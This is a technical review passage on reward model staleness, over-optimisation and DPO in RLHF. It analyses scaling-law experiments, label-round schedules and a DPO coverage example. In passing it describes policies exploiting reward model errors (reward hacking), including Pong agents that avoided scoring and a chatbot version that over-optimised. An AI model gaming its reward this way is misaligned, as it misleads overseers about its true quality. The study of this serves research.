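Tang and colleagues could measure accuracy directly because they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. They fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the larger model's judgments, froze it, and used it to pick the winners while the policy trained for 4,000 steps. They then checked how often the two models agreed on pairs the policy had generated during training. Agreement generally fell as training went on, which they offer as a partial explanation for the later decline in the policy's quality.

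This is the closest thing to a plot of staleness over time, but it comes from one run per task and has a confounder. As a policy improves and its responses become less varied, two responses to the same prompt are likely to be closer in quality and so harder to rank. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the preference model's error on each response stayed the same. A fairer test would be to train a new preference model on the policy's latest responses and compare its accuracy with the old model's on the same pairs.

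### Over-optimisation can happen without an old reward model

Over-optimisation is the stage of training where the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Staleness is one cause, but either can occur without the other. An old reward model may do no harm if the policy has barely changed. If no response is more than 1.1 times as likely under the current policy as under the policy that generated the reward model's training data, the average error can have grown by at most 10%. A policy can also exploit a reward model that has just been fitted.

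The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao (not the Gao of the survey discussed earlier), Schulman and Hilton. They used GPT-3-era models and replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the initial policy, and they held back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then raised the proxy's score, either by training the policy with PPO or by keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ samples.

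In the best-of-$n$ experiments the policy never trains. The samples come from the same model that supplied the labelled responses, so when selection starts the proxy could hardly be fresher. The gold score still rises and then falls as $n$ grows, because picking the top one in thousands is itself a shift towards rare responses. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the method and the reward model, the gold score follows

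$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls back to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

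Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could be optimised further against them before the gold score began to fall. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made none, so a team can't renew a reward model simply by training it longer on the same data.

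Gao and colleagues expect that the true score eventually falls mostly because optimisation leads to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps, and they had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments. Independent noise in the proxy would not cause a fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score, with variance 1, plus independent noise, with variance 0.25, and both are normally distributed. A response whose proxy score is one point above the mean is then, on average, truly $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$ points better than average. Selecting on the proxy gives a true gain a fifth smaller than the proxy gain, but the true score never falls. If Gao and colleagues are right, the $b$ term mostly reflects staleness, including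 the staleness that optimisation itself creates, while noise mainly lowers $a$. They did not test this attribution separately.

Later work found the same shape without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula has half the fitting error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of that divergence, fits about as well as the formula, so the logarithm may not mean much.

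Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true scores of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses, and the labels carry no information about any other. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2M$, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A similar argument shows that a KL divergence of $K$ can't buy a gain of more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, with $p$ for the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt,

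$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

With $p = 1$ and 60,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 11.7, so the limit stops rising once $K$ reaches 11.7, and further movement only adds risk. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only 3%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They checked the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The data are therefore clear evidence of strongly diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-$n$ selection and a reweighting of stored samples, with no policy training. The limit also assumes that reward models do not generalise to responses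 nobody labelled, although real ones do, and that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their quality. Labelling the responses of a partly trained policy breaks the second assumption, because earlier labels have already steered that policy towards better responses.

### What a team can do without new labels

The KL penalty is the most common protection, but KL divergence is an average, whereas the bound on the error depends on the largest ratio. In the worked case above, the KL divergence is only about 1.2, less than keeping the best of ten samples would produce, yet the error grows 32-fold. To hold the rare type to 5% of responses, and the average error to about 0.2, the team would have to cap the divergence at 0.04. Even choosing the better of two samples produces a divergence of 0.19. The penalty doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, so a penalty strong enough to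 prevent the harmful changes would also prevent most of the useful ones.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no benefit over stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the gap between the two scores was larger. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Ackermann and colleagues found that the penalty's strength did affect final quality, and that their default value for PPO was somewhat too strong.

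Stopping early works if the team knows when to stop. The learned score is still rising at that point, so they need an outside measure. One option is a second preference model, as in Bai and colleagues, but it takes half the data and shares many of the first model's errors. Another is a small stream of human comparisons, which requires new labels. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning suggests that stopping too early is better than stopping too late. Stopping at half the best distance keeps about 85% of the peak gain, compared with about 61% at twice the best distance. Without a KL penalty, the distance (the square root of the KL divergence) grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so half the distance means about half the training.

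Another option is an ensemble, meaning several reward models fitted to different samples of the same labels. A team can average their scores, or lower a response's score when the models' scores differ widely. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduce over-optimisation. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. Suppose the squared error on the rare type is four units, of which three are common to all the models and one is independent. Averaging four models then lowers the error only to 3.25. The Pong agents that avoided scoring were trained against an average of three reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) also found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

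Ensembles leave the mismatch between $\mu$ and $\pi$ as it was. Reweighting is an attempt to correct it. People's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so an old label remains true. What has changed is how much it matters. Ackermann and colleagues therefore refit the reward model on the old comparisons, multiplying the loss on each by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\mu(y_c \mid x)\,\mu(y_r \mid x)},$$

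where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. With enough data, the refitted model is the best available for the responses the policy now writes.

The difficulty is getting enough comparisons, because a few can carry much of the total weight. In the worked case, a comparison of two rare responses gets a weight of 1,600, and a comparison of two ordinary ones gets 0.37. Among 60,000 comparisons, the six between rare responses would carry 16% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted examples a weighted dataset is worth, is about 220. The guarantee that Ackermann and colleagues prove has the same weakness. Its error limit is proportional to the largest weight, so if that weight grows tenfold, keeping the limit fixed takes roughly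 a hundred times as many labels. The problem is worse for real responses, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the response becomes about 130 times as likely, and a comparison of two such responses gets a weight of about 17,000.

To control this, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights. They replace the ratio with one that can't exceed 10, then raise it to the power 0.001. By that formula, no comparison can count for more than 1.0023 times its normal weight. In the worked case, every weight would lie between 0.999 and 1.003, which is almost no reweighting.

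The full method nevertheless beat ordinary PPO. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons against the reference summaries, and the new method won 71.4% with two training stages and 73.6% with three, averaged over three runs. The judge was again a reward model, but an experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge showed a similar gain. The extra refits lengthened training by only about a fifth.

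Most of this gain may come from changes other than the weights. At the start of each stage, the method also resets part of PPO's internal state and starts measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. In a single-run ablation, PPO alone had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the KL reference, while keeping the original reward model, raised it to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for the full two-stage method. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the usual variation between runs. Even with the three-stage result of 71.7%, the refitted reward model can account for at most about a third of the gain. The reported ablations don't include a refit with equal weights, so even that share could come from replacing one set of accidental errors with another, which would stop the policy from exploiting the same errors throughout. Stronger weights didn't consistently do better.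 The case for moving the KL reference also depends on the reward model being accurate near the current policy, which weights this close to equal can hardly achieve.

Reweighting also requires the probability that the original policy assigned to each labelled response. Teams that collected their own data have these probabilities, but public datasets often don't include them.

Other methods use new responses from the policy but no new human judgments of them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes one called DIAL, which keeps adapting the reward model to the latest policy's responses while relying on the old preference labels. In the paper's experiments, PPO learned faster with DIAL and did better on a separate evaluation set. Lang and colleagues (2024) generate new labels without human judgments. In the version that Ackermann and colleagues built for comparison,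 the policy answers each prompt ten times, another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and an answer from the largest group counts as better than one from any other group. On the summarisation task, this version had a win rate of 57.1%, lower than ordinary PPO's, though results varied widely between runs. If the policy has developed a fault, most of its ten answers will share it, and the generated labels will then favour answers with that fault.

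## What new rounds of human labels add

Instead of using these workarounds, developers can have people judge the policy's new responses. A label costs about the same whichever model wrote the responses, so the fairest test of fresh labels keeps the number of labels fixed and changes only where the responses come from.

### Continuous labels against labels from the initial model

Ziegler and colleagues ran this test on four tasks. For each, they trained one policy with the continuous system described earlier and another on the same number of labels, all collected on the initial model's responses. Two of the tasks were summarisation. In the other two, the policy continued a book excerpt for 24 tokens, and labellers favoured happy text in one task and vividly descriptive text in the other. Labellers then compared the two policies on 1,024 test inputs per task, and the majority of three labellers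 decided each comparison.

| Task | Labels per policy | Wins for continuous labelling | Wins for initial-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts instead of 64%, without explaining the difference. (The policy also copied whole sentences 71% of the time on that task, so one figure may have slipped into the place of the other, but that is a guess.)

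With 1,024 inputs, the random choice of articles shifts a win rate by only about three percentage points either way. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. In the same set of evaluations, the Reddit policy trained with 60,000 continuous labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so random variation in training can apparently move a win rate by ten points or more. The two summarisation results agree closely, which is somewhat reassuring, but noise alone would put continuous labelling ahead on both tasks one time in four.

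ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a human-written summary, provides little further evidence. Continuous labelling led by about three points on news articles and by only 0.1 on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the three-point gap may be largely noise, because they couldn't afford to repeat runs with human labels. Their news policy trained with 15,000 continuous labels scored higher than the one trained with 60,000.

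The judges also came from the same workforce that had supplied the training labels, and they shared its preference for copied sentences. Even the winning policies lost to a baseline that copies the first three sentences, winning only 45% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 40% on news. Part of the 64% may therefore be due to the policy having learned the labellers' habits more thoroughly. But the researchers read the output and found that the policy trained on labels of the initial model's samples often wrote inaccurate summaries, which suggests that at least some of the gain was real.

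Labels on the initial model's responses would teach accuracy poorly, plausibly because so few of those responses were accurate. The researchers checked 30 of that model's summaries for each task and found only six accurate in each set. If accuracy were independent from one sample to the next, about 41% of the four-way questions would have had no accurate option for the labeller to choose. After continuous labelling, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, mostly because of copying.

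The continuous policies also trained against 20 successive reward models instead of one, so some of their advantage might have come from refitting the reward model rather than from the fresh labels.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues designed their weekly rounds to supply the high-scoring responses that their static data lacked. A policy that has trained to maximise the score should write such responses, so people can fill the gap by labelling its output. Each iteration went as follows:

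1. The team trained the best policy they could and put it into the chat interface.
2. Crowdworkers talked to it, and the response they chose at each turn continued the conversation.
3. The team mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones and fitted new preference models.
4. They trained new policies against these models, starting again from the initial model, and returned to the first step.

To keep the data varied, the team used snapshots from different points in a training run and from different iterations. This also let the team compare policies without extra work, because the two responses shown to a worker could come from different snapshots.

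The final preference model, fitted to all the data, agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% of those where the system had picked the best of several candidates, and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Staleness doesn't explain this drop, because the same preference model had trained on all three kinds of data. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing difficulty of telling good responses apart. The weekly data were also the smallest of the three sets, which gave the model fewer examples to learn from. The accuracies alone don't show whether the newer labels are simply noisier, which would make each one less useful than before, or whether the model still has something to learn from them, in which case more of them would help.

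Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones trained on the static data. The comparison wasn't fair, because the newer policies had over 20% more helpfulness data and better training settings, including a preference model that could process longer conversations.

The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies trained with the same settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. The other used the same total, with roughly 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

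This rules out dataset size and training settings as explanations, and it is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful than further comparisons of the initial model's responses. It doesn't show how much the weekly rounds contributed. Only a third of the mixture came from policies updated by reinforcement learning, and another third came from selecting among the initial model's samples, which doesn't require training a new policy. A third run, with half its labels from the initial model and half from the selected samples, would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of updating the policy.

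The prompts changed along with the responses, because the team drew many of the training prompts from the comparisons, so the two policies trained on different prompts. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably got better during the project, so the later labels may have been better regardless of which responses the workers were comparing.

Weekly rounds did not make the preference model's highest scores reliable either. Crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies rose considerably during training, but not as the scores predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses.

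### Longer series of rounds at Meta

Meta has described two much longer series. *Llama 2* (2023) covers five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons on helpfulness and safety for them, about 12 times Anthropic's helpfulness total, and the labels arrived weekly. The researchers warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on the latest model's responses, so they gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning.

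A later Meta project put numbers on such a fall. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and the team refitted the reward model on all the labels so far each time a batch came in. They then measured every reward model on every batch:

| Labels up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
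|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On logged conversations, a reward model that ranked its own batch correctly more than 70% of the time was often only slightly better than chance about a month later. On conversations that annotators held themselves, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%. Adding the new labels restored accuracy each time, with almost no loss on the older batches.

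A changing policy is probably only part of the cause. The September and October reward models scored almost the same on the November batch, but the October model should have done better if the policy had drifted steadily away from the labelled data. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. Users' conversations and the product's features also changed between batches, and a reward model needs new labels for those changes even if the policy stays the same.

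Seven of the eight versions released after the product's launch raised engagement in week-long tests on randomly assigned users. The exception, version 12, shows that a policy can over-optimise within a single round. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but on prompts from internal testers it did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, after rising by 18.2% for version 11. The team now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treats anything over 65% as a warning.

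Neither project's results show how much of its progress came from fresh labels. In *CharacterFlywheel*, image generation alone raised one engagement measure by 1.7%, and a change of training algorithm raised it by 1.5%. Engagement is also a narrow target, since a character can hold someone's attention without giving good answers. *Llama 2* reports a win rate above 60% against ChatGPT for the last version with GPT-4 as the judge, but human raters gave the largest model 36% wins and 31.5% ties. The number of labels grew with every version, and the reward models were still improving with more data, so the later versions would probably have been better even if every label had come from the first model.

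### What to keep from earlier rounds

A team that labels in rounds has to decide whether to keep the old labels and whether to continue training the policy from its latest weights. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested both choices over four simulated rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, this model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the comparisons, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against that smaller model. They repeated most configurations eight times, which nobody has done with human labellers.

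Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 labels, or a mixed sample of constant size from all the rounds, did worse than pooling but much better than a single round. After one round, policies that moved far enough from the initial model (a KL divergence above about 200) had negative true scores. By the fourth round, all three approaches kept the true score positive at the same distance.

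In the version with only the latest labels, the reward model was trained on no more labels in round four than in round one, so the improvement must come from which responses were labelled, or from chance. Chance is harder to rule out here because this configuration was repeated only four times, while the others were repeated eight times. The team had also used 4,000 labels by round four, since it took three earlier rounds to produce the policy that wrote those responses. Wolf and colleagues don't report what happens when all 4,000 labels are collected in one round on the initial model's responses, which is the comparison a team with a fixed budget would want.

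The small label counts may also exaggerate the benefit of pooling. In the simulations by Gao, Schulman and Hilton discussed earlier, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 could matter far more than going from 20,000 to 60,000. Still, Meta also combined its batches without much forgetting, and keeping old labels only adds computing time to the refit. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, although it became more competitive when the team moved to reward models with 160 million parameters.

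Restarting the policy from the initial model each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from their latest weights over-optimised early and never recovered. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even with new reward models, because their responses had by then become too uniform for further training to change much. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last weights. This method improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarting within four rounds, and its worst runs did not recover.

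Restarting discards useful learning along with the faults, and the rounds can build on each other only through the labels. Anthropic and Meta both restarted anyway. *Llama 2* reports a different kind of forgetting. Up to RLHF-V3, Meta trained each version on the highest-scoring responses from its predecessor alone, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions. The forgetting came from the policy's training examples, so pooling the labels would not have been enough to fix it.

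In the simulation, gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. More rounds may not remove it, because repeated refitting converges reliably only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, since with a weak KL penalty the optimal policy is very sensitive to the reward model's scores.

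### How much of the benefit rounds recover

Of the experiments so far, only the dialogue simulation by Li and colleagues directly compares labelling in rounds with continuous labelling. A 2026 comparison of four labelling schedules, discussed later, is also relevant.

We can roughly estimate the lag under each labeling schedule, meaning the share of the whole training run that has passed since the policy wrote the newest responses in the reward model's data. If all the labels are collected beforehand, the lag grows from zero to 100% of the run and averages 50%. With $k$ equal rounds, it grows from zero to $1/k$ in each round, so it averages $1/(2k)$. On the continuous schedule of Ziegler and colleagues, with 20 fits and no queue, it averages about 4.4%.

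| Schedule | Average lag | Share of the continuous schedule's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All labels before training | 50% | 0% |
| Two rounds | 25% | 55% |
| Three rounds | 17% | 73% |
| Five rounds | 10% | 88% |
| Continuous, 20 fits | 4.4% | 100% |

If the harm is proportional to the lag, three rounds recover nearly three-quarters of the benefit. If the harm grows with the square of the lag, they recover 90%, because rounds eliminate the longest lags first. So rounds plausibly recover most of the benefit if harm builds up smoothly. But a policy that finds a serious loophole early in a phase can exploit it until the next round, as version 12 may have done.

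The calculation also assumes that the policy continues from its latest weights. A policy that restarts each round first produces outputs similar to those labelled in earlier rounds, so its reward model is out of date only once the policy moves further from the starting point than earlier policies did, or in a different direction. Labelling outputs from several snapshots helps here, because the labels then cover the policy's behaviour during training as well as at the end.

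Neither schedule helps with good responses that the policy almost never writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that, under ordinary sampling, a policy that gives the best response a very low probability may never produce it. Suppose a useful kind of response appears once in 100,000 samples. A round of 20,000 pairs then has a 67% chance of containing none, and in that case, training on the round will not make the policy more likely to write one.

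### Which tasks are likely to benefit

How far the policy moves from the initial model seems to be the best predictor of whether new labels help. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the advantage of pooled labels was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the collapse of the first round came beyond that. Ziegler and colleagues held their style policies to divergences of about 10 for happy text and 6 for descriptive text, and fresh labels made no difference there. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because KL divergence adds up over tokens and the simulated responses could be ten times as long. The summarisation policies, however, changed their behaviour a lot. The share of summaries that opened with the source's first three words rose from 1.3% to 28.3% on Reddit posts, and from 10.4% to 77.6% on news articles. Labels on the initial model's output would have included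 few summaries like those the final policy wrote.

Task difficulty probably also matters. On the style tasks, policies trained with 20,000 initial-model labels beat those trained with 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time, so the reward model had apparently learned most of what it needed from the first 5,000. Judging whether a summary is faithful to its source is harder than recognising cheerful text, which a language model can already do. The initial model also produced few faithful summaries for labellers to choose from.

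The number of labels is a weaker guide to whether fresh labels help. The style comparison used 5,000 labels and the summarisation comparison 60,000, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and distance. Ziegler and colleagues didn't run the continuous system on style with 60,000 labels or on summaries with 5,000, so their results don't show that fresh labels matter only when the total is large. Fresh labels seemed to help with 1,000 simulated labels per round and with Anthropic's 44,000 human ones, so a small number of labels doesn't rule out a gain.

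A team can check whether new labels would improve its reward model by paying for one modest round. It would refit the model on the old labels plus most of the new ones, then test the old and new models on the comparisons it held back. A few hundred held-back comparisons would be enough to detect a gap as large as the 15 points in Meta's October batch. If the two models do equally well, the next round can probably wait.

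## Training on a fixed set of comparisons, and what it leaves unconstrained

A team that decides against another round of labels can still train the policy on its old comparisons, without fitting a reward model or generating any responses. The best-known way to do this is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the objective that reinforcement learning uses. The derivation implies that, under certain assumptions, the two methods should reach the same policy. One assumption is that the comparisons cover every response a policy might give, which is not true of any dataset.

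### From the reinforcement learning objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective from the first section is

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

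Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\star)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy and the KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi_\star$.

Nobody can compute this optimum directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ responses of 50 tokens. Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by trial and error instead.

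DPO uses the second formula, which expresses the score in terms of the policy. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. Replacing the unknown optimum with the policy being trained gives a loss for each comparison of a chosen response $y_c$ with a rejected response $y_r$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

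This is the reward model's loss from the beginning of the report, with the reward model's score replaced by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The update's size is proportional to the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is better. That probability is 50% at the start, 12% when the chosen response's reward is two points higher than the rejected one's, and 88% when it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

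With $\beta = 0.1$, a two-point lead requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Small changes in token probabilities can produce this shift because they multiply over a whole response. If both responses are 100 tokens long, it is enough to make each token in the chosen response about 10% more likely and each token in the rejected response about 10% less likely.

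### What it saves

PPO uses the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a value network, which predicts scores to steady the updates. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. It also avoids generating text during training. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) describes generation as typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on existing text.

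A team can also reuse one file of comparisons to train any number of policies. It can inspect every label before training starts, which Ziegler and colleagues couldn't do. But the derivation assumes that the responses came from the reference model. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a language model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference. They did this for Anthropic's 170,000 published dialogues, which came from a model they didn't have. This brings the reference model closer to the data but can't make the two match.

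### When DPO and reinforcement learning should agree

The two methods minimise the same loss on the same labels, one by adjusting a reward model and the other by adjusting a policy. If both find the same scores, the formula for $\pi_\star$ gives both the same policy. For that to happen, three things must be true:

1. Every optimisation is exact, including the reinforcement learning step.
2. The scores that the reward model can represent are the same as the implicit rewards that the policy can represent.
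3. The comparisons cover every response.

Optimising the loss exactly would often be a bad idea. Many public datasets have one labelled pair per prompt, so the chosen response wins every time in the data. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and at the exact minimum the rejected response has zero probability. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that this minimum doesn't depend on the reference model, however large $\beta$ is. In practice, DPO policies stay near the reference model partly because teams stop training early or use weight decay, and the paper notes that such constraints weaken the link to reinforcement learning.

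A reward model trained for too long on the same labels would also push its score differences towards infinity. But a team can stop fitting the reward model and then use $\beta$ to set how far the policy moves. In DPO, the stopping point affects both how closely the model fits the labels and how far the policy moves.

The assumption that a policy can represent the same scores as a reward model is only partly true. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every set of scores corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each prompt, but their proof allows any probability distribution, and a real policy is limited to what its network can learn. The implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, while a reward model produces one number from the whole response. Trained on the same labels, the two could therefore score an unseen response differently.

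Coverage is the hardest premise to satisfy. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call the equivalence "folklore" because it requires the implicit reward to be correct for every prompt and response. Supervised learning can at best make that reward accurate on average, over responses like those in the data.

### Three responses, two of them judged

Suppose the reference model answers a question concisely 40% of the time, rambles 40% of the time and invents a fact the other 20%. People compare the concise answer with the rambling one, and 80% prefer the concise one. Nobody judges the invented answer. Take $\beta = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

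| | Concise | Rambling | Invented | Concise-to-rambling ratio | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventive policy | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Cautious policy | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.21 |

Both policies make the concise answer four times as likely as the rambling one, so both predict that it wins 80% of comparisons. Their DPO loss is 0.22 when the label favors the concise answer and 1.61 when it favors the rambling one. Averaged over all the labels, the loss is 0.50, the lowest any policy can achieve on these data. Yet one policy invents facts half the time and the other a tenth of the time.

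They are two points on a line of solutions with the same loss. The line contains every policy $(0.8s,\ 0.2s,\ 1-s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1, including those where $s$ is close to zero and nearly every answer is invented. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the general case, in which a comparison fixes how two probabilities relate but not their sum. Guo and colleagues call the problem likelihood underdetermination.

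For a complete set of scores, DPO's optimum builds in the KL constraint through the reference model, which is the usual view given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In this example, though, the loss includes the reference model's probabilities for only the concise and rambling answers, not the 20% it gives the invented answer.

Reinforcement learning on the same labels also leaves the invented answer unconstrained, because the reward model has to extrapolate a score for it. If the model correctly scores that answer, say, two points below the rambling one, the optimal policy invents facts only about 1% of the time. If it scores the invented answer 2.3 points above the rambling one, reinforcement learning produces exactly the inventive policy. So a separate reward model helps only if it scores such answers accurately or if something limits the effect of its errors.

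The solution DPO reaches depends on the details of the training setup. If each answer has its own adjustable logit, plain gradient descent raises the concise answer's logit, lowers the rambling answer's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. The resulting probabilities are about $(0.67, 0.17, 0.17)$, which is harmless. But in a simulation by Song and colleagues with 500 separate responses, half of them absent from the data, DPO raised the average probability of the absent half.

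A language model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response, so training on one pair changes the probability of many other responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked a response that was not in the labelled pairs but was already likely before DPO, and found that its probability rose during training.

Moving probability towards responses that nobody has judged can be useful. Suppose a response's score depends linearly on its features, and the rejected response, the chosen one and an unseen one lie along a line in that order. Any such score that ranks the chosen response above the rejected one then ranks the unseen one higher still. Song and colleagues simulated a linear case with 100 responses and 16 features, using 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which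 was not among the 50. Whether a policy should move towards unjudged responses depends on how well the model generalises, which the DPO loss on the labelled pairs doesn't measure.

### How much coverage each method needs

According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the two basic difficulties of offline reinforcement learning are limited coverage and a mismatch between the data and the policy that a team wants to learn. Song and colleagues work out what these difficulties mean for preference fine-tuning. They assume that the labelled responses came from the reference model and that the learned scores have a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on such responses.

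DPO then needs global coverage. There must be a constant $C$ such that, for every policy, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

If this holds, the DPO policy falls short of the best achievable objective by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If it fails, a policy can satisfy the accuracy assumption and still have an objective of minus infinity.

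The proof uses three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. It starts from the optimal policy and lowers the implicit reward of each of the other two responses by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The difference between their rewards is still correct, but their probabilities now sum to $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the third response gets the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.1$, the third response gets 63%. The policy's KL penalty is then infinite, because the reference model gives that response zero probability.

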